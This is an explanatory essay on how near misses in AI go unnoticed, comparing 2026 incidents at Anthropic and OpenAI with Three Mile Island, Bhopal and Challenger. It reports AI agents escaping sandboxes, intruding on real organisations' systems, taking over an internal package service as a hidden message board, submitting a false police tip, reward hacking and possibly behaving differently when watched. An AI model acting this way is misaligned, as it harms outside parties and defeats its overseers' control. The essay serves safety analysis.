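# Hidden near misses in AI: how a serious failure can go unnoticed, and what would count as an early warning

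## What is a near miss, and how can one stay hidden?

In AI safety, a near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or by luck. On 18 July 2026 a model built by the AI company Anthropic sent a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a real Philadelphia police website, and a spam filter stopped it before any investigator read it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

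### From hazard to warning shot

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes such events as a sequence of hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. In Philadelphia, the hazard was an automated test that set a model to work on randomly chosen live web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not rule out submitting forms. A hazard can exist for months without causing harm. It becomes a situation once the system meets the outside world, as the model did when it landed on a page asking the public about a killing. The near miss occurred when the model submitted a tip and the filter caught it. The harm event would have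 been detectives spending days on an invented sighting, or questioning someone because of it.

The word "incident" is looser, but in its most useful sense it covers any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits people had set for it. An incident can also be a near miss for something worse. If a model breaks into a company's database and copies the passwords, that is already an incident, and if nobody goes on to misuse the passwords, it is also a near miss for a larger one.

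Three more terms depend on what happens afterwards. A precursor is an earlier event that shares part of the causal chain of a later accident. The Philadelphia tip is only a candidate, and would become a precursor if an AI system later sent a false report to an emergency line and armed officers responded. An early warning is a sign that arrives in time to act on and changes the estimated odds of a serious failure enough to justify acting. Detection lag is the time between the start of an incident and its recognition by someone able to respond. The tip's lag was 72 days, which is poor timing for an early warning, and Anthropic only then ended the test process that had produced it.

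A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that people widely read as evidence of a larger danger. Whether an incident qualifies depends on how people react as well as on what happened. A dramatic failure can cause widespread alarm even if it reveals little about the danger, and newspapers may never report a dull failure that experts ought to act on.

### Agents, sandboxes and transcripts

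Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from tests of agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps to complete a task. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent fills in forms or runs code itself, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them.

Companies therefore try to test risky skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to cut the agent off from outside systems. A model's attempt at a test task is called an evaluation run, and each run leaves a transcript of the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results.

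Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a "capture-the-flag" exercise given to versions of its model Claude, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact it did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model used the connection to gain unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

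The earliest of those three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not identify them until 24 July, even though the transcripts already existed. An AI near miss can leave a step-by-step record that nobody reads, unlike a near-explosion at a factory, which may leave no trace beyond the workers' memories. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that until the summer of 2026 it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

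A transcript also does not always show why the model acted as it did. At the end of August, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. It was re-running them in altered environments and inspecting their internal states to find out.

### Four ways of staying hidden

In the simplest case, nobody detects the event. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the sandbox was open, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing either. The remedy is better logs, live monitoring and searches of old records, although searches can miss events too. Anthropic later reported that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, from January 2026.

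Finding one such problem should also raise the estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Anthropic learned that it had run 133 million contractor conversations with its bioweapon filters off. It thought the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

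In the second case, somebody sees the event, or an alarm about it, and misjudges what it means. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, including tasks open to reward hacking, which is scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Misreadings like this call for better judgement rather than more detectors, since the monitors had already flagged the tasks. That means stricter rules for dismissing an alarm, and perhaps a second reviewer with no stake in the answer. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria.

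The July intrusions are arguably another example, because Anthropic's explanation of them changed within a month. On 30 July Anthropic judged them closer to a failure of test set-up and operations than to a failure of alignment, the fit between what a model does and what its developers want. By 31 August it blamed both operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, by which the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and the other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The first explanation suggests sealing the sandbox as the fix, but under the second, that would leave part of the fault in the model.

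Third, some people may know of a near miss while those who could act on it do not. The nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the homicide tip and its call to the Philadelphia police are a mild example involving two organisations. The same gap can be more dangerous inside one company, if the engineer who sees the alert can't stop the run and the manager who can never hears of it. Closing the gap requires a reporting channel, with a duty to report, a named person who receives the report, and some protection for whoever sends it. More monitoring would only give more information to people who can't act on it.

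Finally, an event can be public and still go unheeded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* records that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to get past the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher, and that it did so and then posted details of its exploit on several publicly reachable websites. The episode had been public since April 2026, but Anthropic began its search of old transcripts only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In fairness, readers had some reason to take the episode for a demonstration rather than an accident, because Anthropic had told the model to break out, although nobody had asked for the posts. More disclosure does little when the facts are already known. A better remedy is to commit beforehand to which kinds of event will trigger which response.

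### What the databases count

Public databases are the first place to look for how common AI near misses are, but their totals depend heavily on definitions. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary, crowdsourced archive, held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Each report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and several reports can belong to one incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incident records from May to July.

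*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an incident must have led to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or of the laws that protect them, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, but did not, is a hazard.

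Applied to the same three events, the definitions give different answers.

| Event | AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model sends the police a false tip and their spam filter stops it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident (near miss) |
| A robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts itself down | Usually not near harm | Hazard | Incident (near miss) |
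| Detectives act on a false tip from an AI model and injure an innocent person | Incident | Incident | Incident (harm event) |

The OECD counts near misses as hazards, and its wording lets each country decide which hazards to track. But the category is very broad. It includes design and training flaws that have not yet led to any event, so it groups a tip that was actually sent with mere possibilities. The OECD's own monitor, which collects both incidents and hazards from public sources, includes *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry about a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question. The AI Incident Database would exclude such a thought experiment by default. The label matters most where it creates a duty to report, and most laws that require companies to report are narrower than either definition.

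The table's middle row reflects a dispute about where a near miss begins. Atherton and McGregor count near harm only when something independent of the AI system prevented the outcome, such as a worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't qualify. One practical reason for this rule is that AI companies' filters block prohibited requests all the time, and logging every block would overwhelm a database.

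The July intrusions show the drawback of the narrower definition. Anthropic ran those tests without the safeguards it puts on its public models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. So the same attempt by the same model would produce an incident without the safeguards, but with them there would probably be nothing for the database to record. That is a serious loss for anyone trying to foresee accidents, because they need to know how often a model tests its last barrier before that barrier fails. The broader definition, which counts a case as a near miss when a working safeguard prevents harm, suits that purpose better, provided that somebody separates the serious blocks from the routine ones.

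Other collections use different criteria. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, selects cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, whether or not harm resulted. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases. The July intrusions would fit that test awkwardly, because the exercise called for breaking into a system.

Another problem is whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, made up of six runs, four of them against a single company. All six runs depended on an internet connection that should have been closed, so an engineer might count one fault. The OECD monitor covers all three incidents in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting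 Safety Overhaul* (2026).

There are good reasons to group repeated failures together. One fault needs one repair, and if every run counted, a company that tested a hundred times as much would look a hundred times as dangerous. As a compromise, the AI Incident Database uses the category "variant" for a separate event with the same system, much the same cause and much the same harm. It introduced the category because some machine-learning systems produce a large number of incidents. The OECD refers to a "series of events" so that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

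Yet counting several runs as one incident discards evidence. In all four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Four such decisions reveal more about how the model behaves than one does, and a single record hides them. Counting runs also gives a rate, six in 141,006 or roughly one in 23,500, that can be compared with next year's. A count of three incidents doesn't allow that comparison. The two figures serve different purposes, so a database that keeps only one of them will mislead some of its users.

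Even a perfect definition would leave most hidden near misses out of these totals. The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations and normally excludes model errors that stay inside testing. AIAAIC, another repository, counts an event as an incident only if it has become public. An event that nobody detected, or that a company kept to itself, cannot appear in either. Public evidence is also often thin. In an early set of annotated records, the AI Incident Database lists 41 that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 in which the annotators could not tell. Older high-risk industries run surveillance systems specifically for near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

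## What do industrial accidents show about missed warnings?

Much of the near-miss monitoring in older industries began after disasters that someone had foreseen. American aviation set up its confidential reporting system after an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in 1974. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had barely survived the same mistake and warned only their own colleagues. The later disasters at Three Mile Island, at Bhopal and aboard the space shuttle Challenger left detailed records of who knew what beforehand.

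### Incubation and system accidents

The sociologist Barry Turner gave the classic account of how warnings are missed in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He began with the public inquiries into three disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school at Aberfan in Wales. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the stages he found. A community begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. An incubation period follows, often lasting years, in which events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Eventually a trigger exposes the gap in the defences. Disaster and rescue follow, and finally people revise their beliefs.

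Turner gave several reasons why people miss warning signs. They hold rigid assumptions, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or let a lesser problem distract them from a larger one. Information gets lost in complicated organisations, safety rules fall out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. Three years before the Aberfan disaster, a local council engineer wrote to the National Coal Board about the danger from the waste behind the school. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) sorts such failures into blind spots, denial of risk and structural impediments.

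Turner used "incubation" only for signs that people failed to notice or misunderstood. If the only fault was a poor response to a recognised warning, he was inclined to call the result an accident rather than a disaster. This definition is too narrow for Challenger, where several engineers understood the danger but lost the argument.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about foreseeing accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are inevitable in risky technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good the safety devices. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't expect, and if the system is also tightly coupled, each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. Two or more small failures can then combine into what Perrow called a system accident.

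How much early warnings can help depends heavily on how common system accidents are. Even in the 1980s, Perrow thought they were a substantial minority and that most accidents came from a major failure that someone could have prevented. *Barry Turner* records that Perrow later went further and attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and social causes. The 1997 edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, also objected that the concepts of complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and may not be independent.

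### Three Mile Island, 1979

Perrow built his theory on Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Its reactor was cooled by water kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and a relief valve let some out if the pressure rose too far. On 28 March 1979 the valve opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A lamp in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the lamp went out, the operators took it as a sign that the valve had shut.

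Emergency pumps started to replace the lost water, but the operators cut them back. Their gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank while the core ran dry. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

Operators in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. Devanney explains in *A Little Background* that a relief valve stuck open on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was nearly identical. The Davis-Besse crew also saw the level rise and cut back the pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor was new and running at only 9% of full power, so its core produced little heat and was not damaged.

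Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied both reactors, sent an engineer named Joseph Kelly to investigate. In November 1977 he proposed that the company tell its customers when not to shut off the emergency pumps. A colleague replied that the Ohio operators had acted correctly. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo. He warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and he too asked for new instructions. Another department then raised a reasonable technical concern that leaving the pumps on might overfill and damage the system. That question went to a third manager in August 1978 and was still unresolved when the Pennsylvania valve stuck.

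The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had also investigated the Ohio event without alerting other plants to the operators' error. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, kept raising concerns about Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant, and finally got a hearing with two of the commissioners six days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* includes a first-person account by someone who watched the television news that week and could not believe that the staff at Three Mile Island did not know what had happened in Ohio.

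Dunn's memo was about as good as an early warning gets. It identified the mechanism, the likely consequence and a cheap remedy, a new instruction for operators, 13 months before the accident. But the operators worked for other companies, and nobody inside Babcock & Wilcox had a deadline for settling the technical objection. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was therefore a poor example of Perrow's own theory. That seems right about the industry as a whole, which had seen this combination of failures before. Perrow's description still fits the operators on the night, whose instruments and training had not prepared them to understand the situation.

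### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The chemical reacts violently with water, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped over the city. India's official death toll eventually passed 5,000, and other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide has always blamed sabotage by an employee, while most other investigators have blamed poor maintenance and the washing of nearby pipes.

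The plant had leaked before. In December 1981 phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a worker, and early in 1982 a second leak sent about two dozen people to hospital. In October 1982 a leak that included methyl isocyanate reached neighbourhoods outside the plant. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published a series of articles that year warning that the plant could destroy the city. The state's labour minister assured the legislature there was no danger. Keswani was an outsider, and in Turner's account organisations find it easy to dismiss complaints from outsiders.

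In May 1982 a team of Union Carbide's own American engineers audited the Bhopal plant and warned that equipment failure, operating errors or poor maintenance could release toxic material from the units that made and stored phosgene and methyl isocyanate. They noted high staff turnover and weak maintenance of safety valves and instruments, but concluded that the plant posed no imminent danger. The Indian subsidiary drew up an action plan and sent progress reports to the United States. By June 1984 it reported that nearly every item was complete.

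The audit reached people with the power to act, and they acted, at least on paper. But it led to no continuing check that the plant's defences would work together. When the gas escaped, the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cool had been off for months. The scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare tower meant to burn it off. The plant was losing money, and managers had cut both staff and running costs.

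If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if one cause, such as a cost-cutting drive, can disable all three, the true figure may be closer to one in a hundred. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list multiplying small probabilities as one of the ways organisations persuade themselves to dismiss a risk, and add that the figures tend to assume proper maintenance.

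In September 1984, Union Carbide's safety staff warned in a memo that a runaway reaction could occur in the storage tanks at the company's other methyl isocyanate plant, in West Virginia, and that the response might come too late. The company did not send the memo, the last warning before the accident, to its plant in Bhopal, India. As with Davis-Besse, the warning described the right hazard but did not reach the plant where the accident happened.

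### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. The designers assumed that gas would not damage the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers from NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, found that gas had eroded one. They found more erosion after later flights and examined it each time. The worst damage went about a third of the way through a ring, and some officials took this as evidence of a threefold safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, pointed out that the rings were never supposed to erode and that any erosion meant something was wrong.

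In January 1985, on the coldest shuttle launch so far, hot gas got past the first O-ring in a booster joint. That spring, gas burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager waived it for every later flight. In July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board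 died.

The engineers' case that night was weaker than it could have been because the discussion concentrated on the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred on warm days as well as cold ones, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. Every undamaged flight had therefore launched at 66°F or warmer, which the discussion missed by concentrating on the damaged ones. Perrow made a related complaint that accident inquiries examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same features that did not fail.

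The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for years and described it as the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused disaster. Each time a sign of danger appeared, those involved officially acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence, and formally decided that the risk was acceptable. Then the shuttle flew safely, and the accepted level of damage became the baseline for judging the next case. In her account, most of those involved were following the rules, but she still thought pressure on managers was relevant. In an earlier analysis quoted in *Barry Turner*, she held that competition, NASA's structure and its regulatory environment had affected who received information and how they interpreted it.

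Her explanation suggests that reporting a problem may not be enough to prevent an accident. NASA recorded the erosion, discussed it and reported it through official channels, which is most of what reformers ask for. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to dissent is not enough, and that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive instead of reopening the argument each time. The launch constraint of 1985 came close to being such a rule, but the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it himself.

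### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, tested whether people make the same mistake under controlled conditions. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a fictional project manager. According to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, the manager was in charge of an unmanned spacecraft and, under time pressure, skipped a review and did not look into a possible design flaw. Participants read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

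Although the manager made the same decisions in all three versions, participants rated the lucky manager much the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose spacecraft was lost. They were judging the outcome, which the manager did not control. An organisation that promotes people this way will reward some for risks that happened to pay off.

A second set of studies tested how near misses affect later decisions. Participants drove a simulated rover on Mars and decided each day whether to move or wait. In one version, described in the 2011 article, there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm and a 40% chance that such a storm would wreck the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses, in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those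 without the paragraph.

The drivers could be defended on the grounds that surviving a storm is evidence about the risk. For example, if an engineer thinks the chance of wheel failure in a storm is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, the average is 40%. After three safe drives, the lower figure is much more plausible and the average falls to about 12%, so driving on might be sensible. But if careful tests have already established a 40% risk, three safe drives will happen by luck about one time in five and should not change that estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that it did not explain their results. People with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

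These were simulations with fictional stakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a control room, but its direction has held up in other settings. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. They defined near misses more narrowly than most safety engineers do, as good outcomes that depended on chance. People took more risk after such an event if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* draws on this research to argue that most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings beforehand.

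How people describe an event therefore affects what they learn from it, and managers have some influence over the description. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised both safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, in a period when near-miss reporting was low, even though NASA had had 17 years to learn from the Challenger disaster. Foam debris had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches before the strike that led to Columbia's loss.

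Success rates can hide near misses. A pass-or-fail count records every shuttle flight before the Challenger accident as a success. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that a programme with many near misses can look more reliable on such a count than a consistently healthy one with a single freak failure.

None of this means an organisation should stop work at every odd reading. Before an accident, the signs that matter are mixed with many that don't, and inquiries have the benefit of hindsight in telling them apart. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) asks about the dangers of reacting to every weak signal and every whistleblower. But the warnings about Davis-Besse and the O-rings were not weak, because in both cases engineers had physical evidence, an explanation and a specific request.

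### How much of this applies to AI?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating six errors that safety researchers have documented for decades. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they push responsibility onto operators and users. Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI in the use of benchmark scores as a stand-in for safety, in safety reviews that cannot block a release, and in talk of an "AI race".

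The list is persuasive as a set of risk factors, but the evidence that AI companies share them is uneven. The paper's best-documented technology cases are a healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs and Meta's internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Neither involves a near miss at a developer of the most advanced models, and many of the other AI entries are general diagnoses. The 2026 incidents provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic and Irregular each had part of the knowledge needed to see that their sandbox was open, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed accurate alarms about faulty training tasks. Both incidents resemble the failures Turner described, though two examples from one company can't show that the whole industry behaves this way.

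Kroll and colleagues also describe a more encouraging precedent from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. When a service exceeds it, they delay new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. NASA's launch constraint had no such deterrent. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI companies, because a website outage loses money at once, whereas a safety problem that has not yet hurt anyone may cost the company nothing.

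Engineers understand the physics of a reactor or a rocket far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model, which is the usual objection to industrial comparisons. But the difference is smaller than it looks. Thiokol's engineers did not fully understand their rocket joint, which is partly why they lost the argument over temperature. When a theory is incomplete, there is more reason to take unexplained results seriously, but NASA took them less seriously.

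The speed at which AI models change is a greater difficulty. Davis-Besse was such a clear warning for Three Mile Island because the two reactors were nearly identical and would stay that way for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months. A dangerous habit in one model may vanish from the next or return in another form, so a near miss is weaker evidence about future models than the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was about Three Mile Island. The test environments, access rules, contractors and alarm-handling practices around a model tend to change more slowly. Warnings about those should stay useful for longer, and the industrial evidence about them is also the strongest.

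Another difference is that nuclear plants have had mandatory outside inspections for decades, while most AI developers have not. Inspections give outsiders a chance to see a warning, but someone still has to pass it on, and the inspectors' record is mixed. Federal officials examined the Davis-Besse event and still failed to alert other plants.

The hardest difference to get around is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being watched, whereas an O-ring erodes the same way whether or not an engineer plans to examine it. If a model behaves well in tests because it detects that they are tests, a clean record is weak evidence, and a longer one may not help much. A partial parallel is the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, which investigators exposed by measuring the cars on the open road. Volkswagen's engineers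 wrote that software on purpose, but AI developers may not know that their model behaves differently in tests. Developers do have the advantage that they can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, while nobody could repeat Davis-Besse at full power to find out what would have happened.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have also been criticized. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, often from the history of weapons, arms races and treaties. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a single class of device. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that experts disagree about the risks. These objections apply most strongly to proposals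 to copy nuclear institutions wholesale. They matter less to the case of Dunn's memo, which depends mainly on how companies handle bad news and very little on nuclear technology.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies are unlikely to transfer. One of the reviewed studies, by Jeffrey Ding, looked at when the United States helped other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union and China, make their arsenals safer. For complex technologies, useful help required close technical cooperation, and each side risked exposing sensitive information. Rival AI companies face a similar problem when sharing warnings, since a full account of a near miss may also reveal how a model works and what it can do.

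## How did OpenAI miss the signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Nobody there had noticed the attack itself, but staff had come across parts of the same behaviour three times in the previous eight weeks. One of those times, they investigated it and let the test continue. The case resembles Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, except that the warnings and the accident happened inside one company.

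### The test and the sequence of signals

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it puts on its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could download software packages from Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran for its research systems. Many agents shared Artifactory, and it could reach the internet. In Wei and Heim's terms, Artifactory was the hazard, because a weakness in it could connect the agents to one another and to the outside world.

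OpenAI later invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

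OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. The dates and responses below come from that report, and the last column shows how each signal stayed hidden.

| Date | Signal | Who at OpenAI saw it | Response | How it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training probes the package service for a way onto the internet | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | None | Nobody detected it |
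| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team | None that OpenAI has described | Some staff knew, but those in charge of incident response did not |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | On-call responders | They investigated and let the run continue | Staff detected it but misjudged it |
| 4–5 July | The package service crashes, and agents turn out to have taken it over | Responders and their leaders | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | Leaders saw the takeover but not what lay behind it |
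| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody | None | Nobody at OpenAI detected it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI staff | They asked whether OpenAI's data was affected | The news was public, but OpenAI did not take it as a warning about its own agents |
| 19 July | Agents use credentials inside OpenAI in an unusual way | Responders | They began stopping the tests that day | They recognised it |

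### May: messages between agents

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from documents stored online, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent kept trying and eventually probed the package service for a way out. This was a near miss because the attempt failed.

Four days later another agent needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the service asking other agents for it. On 13 May more agents found such notes and began adding their own, and the service gradually became a message board. The same day, an agent looking for the missing file searched Hugging Face with a user's login credential already exposed on the internet.

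The agents probably did more than that on 13 May. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the site's defences, but saw no sign of a breach. OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the new findings. Still, nobody publicly identified the probing until Wiedermann-Moeller did, four months later.

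By 26 May agents had used the package service to reach the open internet. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as some of the internet access, which the rules forbade. OpenAI has not said whether the team understood how the agents were getting online, and the people responsible for security incidents apparently did not hear of the sighting. The common account leaves the sighting out, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* slightly overstates it by saying that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online.

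OpenAI has also not said which team it was, what the team concluded or whom it told. When WIRED asked why staff who knew of the message board had not alerted the security leaders, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the technical report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. This gap is serious because each possible failure needs a different remedy. The team may have thought the behaviour harmless, reported it to someone who did not pass it on, or assumed that another team was dealing with it. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident could tell such failures apart because they could read the memos.

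Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) in the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. The Times saw the messages, but its sources are anonymous.

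The executives received the warning in those emails and answered it, so none of the four ways of staying hidden quite fits. They put the schedule first, as the managers at Morton Thiokol and NASA did before the Challenger launch. The emails described a hazard rather than a particular event, so they were easier to put off than a report that agents had already got out. The team that saw the agents online in late May had the concrete evidence the emails lacked, but it is not clear that anyone ever connected it with the emails.

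### 27 June: an alert that responders investigated

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were also using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

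This was probably OpenAI's best opportunity. The responders had a live alert and had correctly identified the source, and the first intrusion into Hugging Face was still two weeks away. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, they had the facts, but they misinterpreted them.

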